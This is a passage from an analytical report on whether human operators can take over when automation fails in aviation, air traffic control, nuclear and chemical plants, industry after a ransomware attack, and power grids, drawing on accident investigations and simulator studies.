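The takeover lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The invalid airspeed readings that caused it lasted only about a minute, but by then the crew had a much worse problem.

Pilots learn early in their training to recover from a stall by lowering the nose. This crew may have failed to do so partly because an A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The loss of reliable speed data had switched this protection off. The copilot who was not flying read out the message about this, but his colleague kept making inputs that were safe only with the protection on.

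The equipment then made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system treated such readings as invalid. When the pilot flying did lower the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes directed him to raise the nose. The two control sticks are not linked, so the other copilot could not feel his colleague's inputs.

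AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the agency's finding that "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" followed the loss of speed readings. Flying's *The Final Chapter* concludes that almost all the events leading to the crash had to do with the crew's training and expectations. That conclusion gives too little weight to the probes, the flight director and the warning, each of which misled the pilots or left them without information.

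The accident is weak evidence of skill decay. BEA found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and small movements of the stick have large effects, so they may never have had the skill they needed. The usual out-of-the-loop explanation also fits poorly, because the pilots had been discussing the weather and had just steered around part of it. They lost track of what the aircraft was doing mainly after the takeover, while one of them was flying it by hand.

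### A crew that took over successfully

Three weeks later the same thing happened to another A330, Northwest Airlines flight 8 from Hong Kong to Tokyo. The speed readings dropped in bad weather near southern Japan, and the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The pilots set a nose angle and engine thrust they knew would keep the aircraft flying safely, and held both while they flew out of the weather. The readings returned within a few minutes, and nobody was hurt.

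This takeover needed little manual flying skill. In steady cruise an aircraft will keep flying at roughly the same speed if its angle and thrust stay the same, so the safest response was to change very little. But the crew did need to recognise the fault and remember the right response. They had one advantage over the Air France pilots, because the earlier crash was already worldwide news and the speed probes were already under suspicion.

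Other crews had coped without that warning. BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009* reviewed 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings at high altitude. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the crews generally kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude unless they chose to descend. Most crews therefore managed the takeover, some without ever identifying the fault, and the crash was an unusual outcome. In Casner's simulator, too, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although only five added thrust.

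### When skilled people cannot keep up

Air traffic control resembles a control room more than a cockpit does. Its operators work in teams, manage traffic across a whole network, and can often reduce the demand on the system. A failure in Britain on 28 August 2023 shows a limit on takeover that has nothing to do with skill.

NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into data for its controllers' screens. That morning it received a plan containing two distant navigation points with the same code. The software could not identify which part of the route crossed Britain, and it stopped rather than pass on data that might be wrong. The backup received the same plan and stopped too.

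Controllers could still see and direct aircraft. Staff knew how to enter flight plans by hand, but they could process only about 60 an hour, while the software handled several hundred. The controllers' system held enough data for another four hours, after which NATS had to restrict traffic. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS did not call the manufacturer, whose engineers helped find the cause, for more than four hours. By then the stored data had run out.

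Suppose 400 flight plans arrive each hour and staff can enter 60 of them by hand. The backlog would grow by 340 an hour, or by 280 if training doubled their speed. To keep up at the usual speed, NATS would need nearly seven times as many people, all of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company's staff can therefore be skilled enough to do the task without the automation and still have far too little manual capacity, which is the amount they can do in an hour.

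NATS could close the gap safely by keeping aircraft on the ground. A grid crew that falls behind can disconnect customers, which is a harsher equivalent.

### From the cockpit to the control room

Pilots probably have more chances to practise than the operators of a highly automated plant. Nearly every flight includes a planned takeover, when a pilot switches off the autopilot before landing. Even Haslbeck's long-haul pilots did this about three times a month. An operator whose software handles every routine fault may go years without a comparable takeover. Pilots' recent practice counted for more than their total hours, so companies may be wrong to treat an operator's 20 years on shift as proof of readiness.

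The kind of skill also matters. Control room work, such as keeping track of a process and checking one reading against another, is closer to the navigation and fault-finding that Casner's pilots did badly. It involves little that resembles holding an aircraft on a radio beam, the skill he found largely intact. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, predict that AI assistants will erode skills more than autopilots do because they take over more of this thinking, but they knew of no research that had tested this.

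Slower processes give operators time that the Air France crew lacked. With half an hour, the copilots could have read the procedure for unreliable airspeed and compared their instruments. But extra time helps only if operators realise that they have to take over. An alarm alerted the Air France crew when the autopilot disconnected, whereas the Marshall pipeline operators worked from the wrong explanation for 17 hours.

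Larger crews can divide the work, and a colleague may catch a mistake. The Air France captain was in a position to catch one when he returned after about a minute and a half, because he had not taken part in the earlier decisions. But the stall warning stopped as he arrived, and the two copilots could not tell him what had happened. Someone joining a control room crew during an emergency needs readings that show the current state of the process and how it got there, because the operators already in the room may be unable to explain it.

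## How have operators of nuclear and chemical plants coped with rare emergencies?

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began with a fault its operators knew well. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed. But for more than two hours the crew did not realise that cooling water was escaping through an open valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

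In this type of reactor, water carries heat away from the uranium fuel in the core and is kept under enough pressure that it does not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, controls the pressure. That morning, a relief valve at the top of the tank opened to let off excess pressure, then failed to close. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer.

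| What the crew saw | What they inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's indicator light went out | The valve had closed | The light followed the electrical command to close, but the valve had stuck open |
| The pressurizer level rose | The system held too much water | Water was escaping through the valve, and steam forming elsewhere pushed the level up |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve was leaking slightly, as it had before the accident | Hot coolant was pouring through the pipe |
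| The main coolant pumps vibrated | The pumps might be damaged if they kept running | They were pumping a mixture of water and steam |

The automation had correctly started emergency pumps about two minutes into the accident, and they were replacing the lost water. The crew soon cut back the pumps' flow because the pressurizer seemed too full.

Their training explains much of this decision. It had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam a small disturbance could cause a damaging jump in pressure. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that their training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure. In the faults they had practised, a high level meant plenty of water, so each session strengthened a rule that failed in this accident.

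Skill decay is a poor explanation for the Three Mile Island crew's mistake, since the crew quickly and confidently applied what it had learned. More practice on the same simulator would probably have made the wrong response even more automatic. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had also cut back emergency cooling when a relief valve stuck open in 1977. The reactor was at low power, they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. Some of the manufacturer's engineers saw the danger, but their warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

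A supervisor who arrived during the 1979 accident helped end the leak by suggesting that the crew close a backup valve in the same line. The emergency was slow enough for a fresh look to help, unlike the one the Air France captain joined, but by then the core had already suffered severe damage.

### Familiar accidents in an unfamiliar form

Modern crews practise many more accidents, on better simulators. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) examined how such crews cope when a familiar accident lacks its usual signs. (HRA is human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task.) Fourteen licensed crews took part at Halden, the Norwegian centre that also supplied the data for Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment on automation. The operators had worked at nuclear plants for an average of 21 years.

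Each crew faced two versions of a steam generator tube rupture. Thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator separate the reactor's radioactive water from the clean water that becomes steam. When a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water. The crew must find the leaking generator and isolate it, by closing its steam outlets and stopping its water supply, before it overfills and releases more radioactivity.

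In the simple version, radiation alarms sounded almost at once. In the complex version, a main steam pipe broke at nearly the same time as the tube. Valves closed automatically to contain the break, and the researchers made the remaining radiation indications fail. The best clue left was the rising water level in one generator.

| Measure | Simple rupture | Complex rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify and isolate the generator | 10 to 21 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |
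| Median time | 15 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Researchers' time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting the emergency procedure to choosing the rupture procedure | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
| Average time for the isolation itself | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The crews spent almost all the extra time on diagnosis. Once they knew what had happened, they isolated the generator nearly as quickly as in the simple version. They normally practised a tube rupture in a simulator twice a year. Most said they had trained for every event in the complex version, but not necessarily for that combination.

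The written procedure called for a radiation check, but in the complex version most crews found no radiation. Few if any considered that the closed valves would keep radioactive steam from reaching the detectors. Six crews moved on to a procedure for stopping the emergency water supply. Two of these crews followed a warning on its reference page to the right procedure, and the other four had to return to the original one. Most crews eventually chose the rupture procedure based on their own understanding of the water level, without a written instruction to do so.

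A crew's speed in the familiar, simple version did not reliably predict its speed in the complex one. One crew took 14 minutes and 22 seconds on the simple rupture, slightly faster than the median, but more than 45 minutes on the complex one, the slowest time recorded. The only crew to miss the limit in the simple version met it in the complex version. With 14 crews, some of this may be chance, but a company that tests only the standard drill could easily misjudge which crews are ready for a rare emergency.

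*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, which analyses the Halden experiments alongside a smaller US study, notes that several crews that missed the time limit still went on to control the accident. The researchers based their limits on how quickly they expected trained crews to act, and these were often stricter than the limits in ordinary safety studies. The paper adds that the complex scenarios would be rare in a real plant.

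The Halden crews also faced a total loss of water to the steam generators. In the difficult version, two of the three level gauges stuck above 12%, the level at which the procedure called for an emergency method of cooling, so a crew that relied on those gauges would never have started it. Some crews acted too late to prevent the generators from drying out, but all ten crews in the analysis started the emergency cooling within 25 minutes of dryout. This is encouraging, but ten successes are too few to show that failure is rare. If one crew in ten normally failed, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten would succeed.

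Some operators followed procedures literally even when they understood the goal, apparently to reduce the mental effort of a stressful situation. They might wait for the plant to get worse because it had not yet met a written condition. Operators need to understand the process to recognise when such a condition no longer fits the situation.

Specialists who estimate human error also had trouble with these scenarios. Before seeing the results, several teams predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. Even without the highest and lowest estimates, their predictions for the tube ruptures typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100, and many were too low for the hardest tasks. Safety calculations for rare emergencies may therefore underestimate how likely operators are to fail.

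### When the alarms come too fast to read

Crews in the complex tube rupture lacked one important signal, but operators of a chemical plant or refinery may receive too many. A single fault can push dozens of temperatures, pressures and levels beyond their limits, and each may have its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Software made the problem worse, because adding an alarm to a computerised control system costs far less than wiring a new light into a panel.

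On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators tried for more than four hours to restore normal production, while an outlet valve on one vessel stayed shut and the control system showed it as open. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had been misleading in a similar way. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel until they overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable material, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

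According to the official investigation report, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm needed ten seconds of attention, the two operators together would have needed 23 minutes, more than twice the time they had. Under ISA-18.2, a later industry standard, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator is a flood, and these operators received about 125 each per ten minutes.

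At that rate, alarms stop helping operators notice problems. Operators may silence them just to think, and an important alarm looks much like the hundreds around it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process. Piecing together the state of a refinery from separate screens takes attention, which the alarms had already used up.

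Better manual skill would have done little about the flood. The regulator's list of causes includes attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. In this takeover, the operators had to decide to stop production while the situation was still uncertain. Operators who practise only restoring a process after a fault may find that decision hard, because they have learned from every exercise that the process can be saved.

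### Running an aluminium company by hand

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, returned to manual work more successfully after a cyberattack in March 2019. Ransomware, which makes files unreadable until the victim pays, disabled computers across the company and affected 160 sites, according to *Northmen vs. pirates*, a business school case from IMD. Norsk Hydro refused to pay. It isolated its plants from one another and used paper and manual procedures while it rebuilt its computers from backups.

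Norsk Hydro's smelters in countries including Norway, Qatar and Brazil kept running under manual operation, while several of its extrusion plants shut, according to BusinessLIVE's *Aluminium producer Norsk Hydro shuts several plants after cyberattack* (2019). A smelter uses electricity to extract molten aluminium from its ore, and the metal solidifies if the power stays off for many hours. Extrusion plants, which press metal into shapes for customers such as carmakers, can stop without this danger.

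BTW Media describes the recovery using the company's updates. Energy production and the bauxite and alumina business, which supplies the raw material for smelting, ran normally. Smelting and the production of rolled products continued with more manual work. The extrusion business was at about 50% of normal capacity two to three days after the attack, and most of its units had reached 70% to 80% after a week.

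The extrusion business probably suffered most because it depended most on information. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* says the business made tailored products for more than 30,000 customers. A worker who knows how to run a press may still have no way of knowing which shape to make next.

The same account describes how staff filled such gaps. At a Belgian plant, a long-serving sales manager happened to print the entire order book hours before anyone identified the attack, and the printout became the basis of a complete manual system. A German plant had printed a list of its 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan. British technical staff drew plans with pencil and ruler and sent them to customers by fax or WhatsApp. Elsewhere in the company, staff took old manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees.

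Knowledge of how to work without the computers was therefore partly on paper and partly in the memories of older staff, and some of it survived by luck. Retired employees can help only while enough of them remember the manual process. To rely on this fallback, a company would have to print its essential data regularly and have younger staff try working from it.

BTW Media reports that the company estimated the attack's financial impact in 2019 at 650 million to 750 million kroner, and later gave a figure on its website of about 800 million, or roughly $90 million at the time. Much of the loss fell on the extrusion business. But the company reported no safety incident, and it kept supplying many of its customers.

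This case is only moderate evidence of takeover readiness. The ransomware struck office and production-planning computers rather than the machinery's controllers, so "manual operation" often meant working without digital orders and records. The staff also had days to improvise. In Denmark they bought a server and 25 computers and wrote a new system for the factory floor, which no reactor crew could do during a tube rupture. Still, the case shows that a company can control dangerous processes without much of its software if the remaining work is simple enough, or slow enough, for the people available.

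### Reactors that need no skilled takeover

Some designers of new nuclear reactors want to avoid the takeover problem by building reactors that would shut down and cool in an accident without anyone having to act. If that works, a small crew could supervise several reactors, possibly from a distant control center, without the emergency skills that operators needed at Three Mile Island.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows for such designs in a regulation called 10 CFR Part 53. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional for companies seeking a licence, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) explains how the rule treats operators. Morrow and Hughes Green are NRC psychologists who study how people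 work with nuclear technology.

The rule separates plants by whether they need operators to act in an accident to reach a safe outcome. Those that do are called interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities. To qualify as a self-reliant-mitigation facility, a design must meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. Such a facility may use "generally licensed" operators instead of ones the NRC licenses individually, as Perkins Coie, another law firm, explains. The rule also allows for the possibility of smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*.

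Part 53 requires a plant's design to follow state-of-the-art human factors principles, which fit equipment and tasks to human abilities, wherever people perform or support safety or emergency functions. NRC staff can examine a design more closely when it is new or when safety depends more on its operators.

The physical argument for reactors that cool themselves is strong. A few hours after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces heat at about 1% of full power. For a reactor the size of the one at Three Mile Island, that is around 28 megawatts, enough to melt the core if cooling stops. For a very small, 10-megawatt reactor, it is only 0.1 megawatts, which can escape through the vessel into the surrounding air or ground if engineers design for it. Larger reactors can also cool themselves if they spread their heat over a big enough structure. In 2023, engineers at the Shidaowan plant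 in China cut the power supply to two reactor modules, each producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down naturally.

If a reactor cools without operator action, a loss of skill cannot stop the cooling. Operators may forget how to restart the reactor efficiently, but that costs money rather than endangering the public. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for the same reason.

The case is weaker for accidents that the designers did not analyse. Natural cooling may depend on an open air duct, an intact vessel or a valve that moves when its power fails. If an earthquake blocks the duct, somebody may need to clear it. A reactor that responds slowly could leave days to bring in specialists, but only if somebody notices the problem. At Three Mile Island, the crew held to a wrong explanation for more than two hours despite the evidence in front of them.

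Operators can also interfere with equipment that is working. The Three Mile Island crew would have done better in 1979 to leave the emergency pumps alone. Designers therefore have to show both that a reactor needs no help from operators and that a confused operator cannot easily defeat the cooling. They could give operators few controls beyond a shutdown button, which would also leave operators with few skills that could decay.

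Morrow and Hughes Green see a greater difficulty in highly autonomous plants where people are still expected to intervene in unforeseen conditions, the situation Bainbridge described. They expect long quiet periods followed by sudden peaks in demand on operators, and they recommend regular training and realistic simulation. They also warn that someone supervising several reactors might act on the wrong one.

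Plans for smaller crews also assume that automation frees people's attention. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues tested this in two NRC simulator studies, reported in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. Participants played reactor operators, with software that either needed their consent to act or acted unless they objected. The second arrangement is more automated and can limit the time operators have to check the software's choice. It sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it made participants feel more rushed, particularly during simpler tasks.

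With remote operation, one failure could also affect many plants at once. The ransomware at Norsk Hydro spread through shared computers to sites in many countries. A lost connection could cut a control center off from every reactor it supervises. Reactors that don't need operators to act could all shut down and cool themselves while staff restored the connection. If the reactors did need operators, a crew sized for one emergency at a time would face several at once and might have to send people to each site.

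## How ready are grid control centers to run without their automation?

A power grid needs operators during an emergency, unlike a reactor that cools itself. If a control center loses its software, the crew has to keep running the grid with whatever still works.

Operators already do part of this work themselves. They telephone power stations, open and close circuit breakers (the heavy switches at the ends of a line) by remote control, and decide when a line can go out of service for maintenance. But they base these actions on a picture of the grid that software assembles, and without it even a skilled crew may not know that it needs to act.

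### What the energy management system does

The main software in a grid control center is the energy management system. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, says the system's primary purpose is to help operators maintain situation awareness and control equipment remotely. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on a 2003 blackout, explains the system's parts.

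The bottom layer, called SCADA, collects measurements from power stations and substations (the sites where lines meet) and carries the operators' commands back to them. The measurements are incomplete and slightly wrong, so a program called a state estimator fits them to a mathematical model of the network. If meters show 500 megawatts entering a substation on one line and 300 and 190 leaving on two others, with nothing else connected, at least one reading is wrong, because the power entering should equal the power leaving. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate changes each reading by the same amount, to 496.7, 303.3 and 193.3, which balance. The estimator does this for the whole network at once and also estimates values that no meter measures. But the model must correctly show which lines are in service. If a line has tripped and the model still includes it, small corrections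 may not make the readings fit, and the estimator may produce no usable answer.

Contingency analysis, a simulation that the security desk at Holyoke ran every few minutes, starts from this estimate. The software removes one component at a time from the model and lists any line that would then overload. A grid that could lose any single component without exceeding its limits is called N-1 secure. Alarms appear only after something has happened, such as a breaker opening or a voltage passing its limit.

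| Function lost | What the crew lacks | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Notice that something has changed | Scan the screens continually, if it knows the alarms are off |
| State estimation | A consistent picture of the whole network | Read the raw measurements and telephone its neighbours |
| Contingency analysis | Warning of which next failure would cause an overload | Use plans made earlier, while the grid still resembles the one they were made for |
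| SCADA | All its readings and remote control | Telephone power stations and send staff to substations |

### Ohio, 2003: 88 minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stalled while processing a single event. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The system had no alarm for this kind of failure, so the operators received no notice that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have found most of what they needed by searching their screens, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

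When the server running the alarms failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Some screens then took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Chart recorders kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and apparently no one noticed. Computer staff, alerted by an automatic page, restarted the first server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

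Three high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:42, each after touching an overgrown tree while carrying less than its emergency limit. AEP, a neighbouring utility, had telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about an earlier brief trip on one of these lines, and called again at 15:19 after equipment at the site had confirmed the trip. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed without warning, and its operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. This led AEP's staff to decide a minute later that their own equipment's record was a "fluke", although that equipment was working.

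More calls followed, including several from a nuclear plant reporting voltage swings, but the operators thought the trouble was on somebody else's grid. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, one of them told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. This is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer problem. Another major line disconnected at 16:05:57, and the failure spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power.

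The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon, before 16:05:57 would have averted the wider blackout. A smaller cut before 15:41 would also have kept the last line in service. However, FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its emergency plan relied on calling staff out to operate switches. A crew that understood the problem at 15:05 would have had an hour to decide and get people into place, but by 15:42 only 24 minutes remained, which may not have been enough.

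MISO, the regional organisation that was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid, also had a failure that went unnoticed at first. An analyst corrected an error in its state estimator but forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on, and went to lunch. When his colleagues discovered this, the program still could not solve because its model included another line that had tripped. MISO's state estimation and contingency analysis were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

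The blackout is much better evidence of lost situation awareness and automation bias than of skill decay. FirstEnergy's operators trusted the absence of alarms over repeated telephone calls. They had little emergency skill to lose, because they had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training or other formal preparation for emergencies.

Ordinary experience may have misled the operators in the 2003 events, who described the falling voltages as typical of a warm summer day. PNNL, a US government laboratory that studied grid operators' awareness, found that people in those events repeatedly treated readings beyond the traditional limits as normal because such conditions were common.

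It was also harder for operators to combine the clues because the control room had no map board showing the network's main lines, some operators worked across the hall from others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. That judgement is fair if those decisions include running a grid with alarms that could fail without alerting operators.

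### How often control centers lose these tools

Control centers still lose parts of their energy management systems fairly often. NERC analysed 521 such events that companies voluntarily reported between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year across North America.

Individual operators still rarely experience these failures. If 150 control centers had shared those events equally, each would have had one about every 19 months. With six crews taking turns, as at Holyoke, a given operator would have been on shift for one roughly every ten years. Operators therefore cannot rely on real failures for practice.

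The records are less informative about how long the tools stay down. A reporting standard in force since April 2019 uses a threshold of 30 continuous minutes, and NERC (2021) warns that it may have changed how companies judge whether to report the loss of only some functions. Short and partial failures are therefore probably undercounted. FirstEnergy's failure began as a partial one, and it was dangerous because most of the system still seemed to work.

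Under NERC's rules in 2003, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after the first line failed to make its grid N-1 secure again. A crew whose contingency analysis is down for 30 minutes could use up all of that time without learning that the grid is insecure. The failures in Ohio lasted longer. FirstEnergy's alarms were down for almost two hours before the cascade, and MISO's analysis was down for almost four hours.

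### Ukraine, 2015: closing the breakers by hand

When Ukrainian operators lost control of their grid on 23 December 2015, they knew immediately. Attackers had broken into the computers of three regional distribution companies, which deliver power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Some operators watched the mouse pointer move across their screens as the attackers used the companies' remote controls to open breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

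The attackers also disabled equipment that the control rooms needed to reclose the breakers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies still had only limited remote control long afterwards.

This was possible because the breakers were undamaged and had manual controls, and the companies had people who could reach them. Closing a breaker on site is also a short task that field crews know from maintenance work. Most importantly, the high-voltage grid was still running, so crews could restore power by reconnecting customers to a live supply, without having to start power stations or balance a grid from nothing.

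The number of people mattered as much as their skill. If 30 substations each need an hour of one crew's time, including the drive, ten crews can finish in three hours, but three crews need ten. A company that has cut its field staff because remote control made them seem unnecessary would have a much longer blackout, even if its remaining crews are highly skilled.

Ukraine's success is therefore encouraging evidence about local distribution grids with accessible manual controls, but weaker evidence about transmission grids. On a transmission grid, closing a breaker at the wrong moment can overload other lines or damage equipment, and the crew on site cannot see the rest of the network.

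### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a 90-second collapse

Driving to a substation would have taken too long to help during the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to a summary of the final report in the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal lost 5,900, all the power their customers were using.

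ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission grid operators, published the report. A 49-member panel from grid companies, regional coordination centers and regulators wrote it, chaired by experts from two unaffected grid companies. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in voltage regulation, and generators in Spain that rapidly cut their output or disconnected.

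Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering any net energy. Supplying more of it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. In Spain, the voltage rose until generators began to disconnect. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect.

A person could do almost nothing in those 90 seconds, and a quick reaction could have been the wrong one. Disconnecting customers would have helped in Ohio, where the lines were overloaded and the voltage was falling. But when voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Automatic equipment disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but it could not stop the collapse.

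Operators had more influence in the preceding half hour. Power and voltage began to swing at about 12:03, and crews responded by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines inside Spain. These steps damped the swings but also raised the voltage. An operator who foresaw the danger could have used the time to connect equipment that absorbs reactive power. Starting another power station might have taken too long, since a large gas-fired plant can need an hour or more to start from cold.

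The panel's list includes gaps in control and uneven abilities to stabilise the grid, so technology was part of the problem, although Digital Substation summarises the event as a failure of voltage management and "not a technology problem". Saving the grid required automatic voltage control that worked, and operators who kept a wide enough margin before generators began to disconnect. After that point, better takeover skills would not have saved it.

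### Restarting a dead grid

The operators' main work came after the collapse, when they had to restore power. This took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Hydroelectric plants and connections with France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators.

Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can produce any. Restoration after a blackout therefore begins either at a live connection to a neighbouring grid or at a plant that can start alone, often a hydroelectric one. Operators energise a line from there to another power station, start that station, and reconnect customers in small blocks to give the generators a steady load. They build several islands of live network this way. Before joining two islands, they have to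 match the frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current on both sides.

Routine work teaches little of this, because a small grid behaves so differently from a large one. Generators typically have controls that let the frequency fall slightly as they take on more load. With a common setting of 5% on a 50-hertz grid, the frequency settles lower by

Δf = 0.05 × 50 × (added load ÷ total generating capacity)

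Reconnecting 20 megawatts of customers on a grid with 30,000 megawatts of generators lowers the frequency by less than 0.002 hertz, too little to notice. On an island with only 200 megawatts of generators, the same step lowers it by 0.25 hertz. Reconnecting 100 megawatts there at once would lower it by 1.25 hertz, and automatic equipment would start disconnecting customers again. The frequency initially dips further than these figures because generators take some seconds to respond. Customers also draw more power than usual after a long blackout, because every refrigerator and heater starts at once, so the operator can't rely on a district's demand from before the blackout.

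Most operators will restore a blacked-out grid only in drills. If the skill faded at the average rate that Tatel and Ackerman found for accuracy in movement skills, operators would lose more than half of what they learned in a yearly drill before the next one. Nobody seems to have tested whether restoration skills fade at that rate.

The Iberian crews still succeeded, which suggests that preparation outside routine work can be enough. But they could draw power from neighboring grids that were still running. Control centers also have backup power, so a blackout alone does not turn off the operators' screens. Restarting a grid while the energy management system is down would be harder than what either the Iberian or the Ukrainian crews faced.

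### AI that advises and systems that act

Machine learning has entered grid control mainly through forecasts. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey of about 110 experts, just over half of them from grid operators and utilities. Sixty-three percent thought machine learning was important for operating the power system, particularly for improving human decisions and forecasting demand and renewable energy. Half said interest in their organisations was scattered, with isolated prototypes and no common plan.

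A demand forecast is one of the easier tools to do without. Operators regularly see its errors because they can compare it with actual demand within the hour, and if it fails they can use demand from a similar past day instead.

Tools that advise operators on what to do are newer. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of Germany's, has worked on AI support for congestion, which occurs when lines cannot carry all the power that market trades would send through them. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one such tool with its users. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) attributes the demand for these tools to renewable energy, which brings more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and more information for operators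 to take in.

*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI system that analyses SCADA alarms on computers at the site. It could help with alarm floods like the one at Milford Haven, but it also adds another program between an event and the operator. If that program stalls, operators may see no new alarms and assume the grid is normal, as they did in Ohio. A simple safeguard is to feed the tool a dummy event every minute and sound a separate alarm if it fails to report one. Because the model runs on site, it can keep working without an internet connection, but a local server failure could still stop it.

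The systems that act without an operator, such as line protection and the new Nordic reserve system, mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. The AI tools at TenneT and in Choi's presentation leave a person to act, although Britain's planned AI-powered dispatch of renewable generators would come closer to acting on its own.

This distinction protects operators' skills less than it seems to, because operators who only approve recommendations get little practice in making decisions. Advisory software that takes its data from the state estimator can also repeat the estimator's mistakes. If MISO had used such software in 2003, the software might have recommended sending power over a line that had already tripped.

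### What grid operators expect

Operators see a need for more automation but worry about working without it. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential for an increasingly volatile grid but were concerned about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant.

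Svensson's thesis reports fuller answers from what appears to be the same questionnaire. Nine of the 15 respondents were optimistic about more highly automated tools, and 12 expected them to make their work more efficient. But nine were dissatisfied with their current tools. One engineer wrote that tools were often put into use before they were fully tested, and that training sometimes meant learning by doing.

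An analyst who considered manual operation a thing of the past still wondered whether crews would keep "the manual fallback procedures fresh". Another respondent doubted that operators wanted the skills they would gain from automation instead, such as finding bugs and learning how the algorithms work. A third wanted to stop double-checking so many numbers and trust the calculations. That would save time, but operators learn what a plausible answer looks like partly by checking calculations. The engineers who switch lines in and out of service reported no change in their tasks, so automation may be affecting some skills needed in a crisis much sooner than others.

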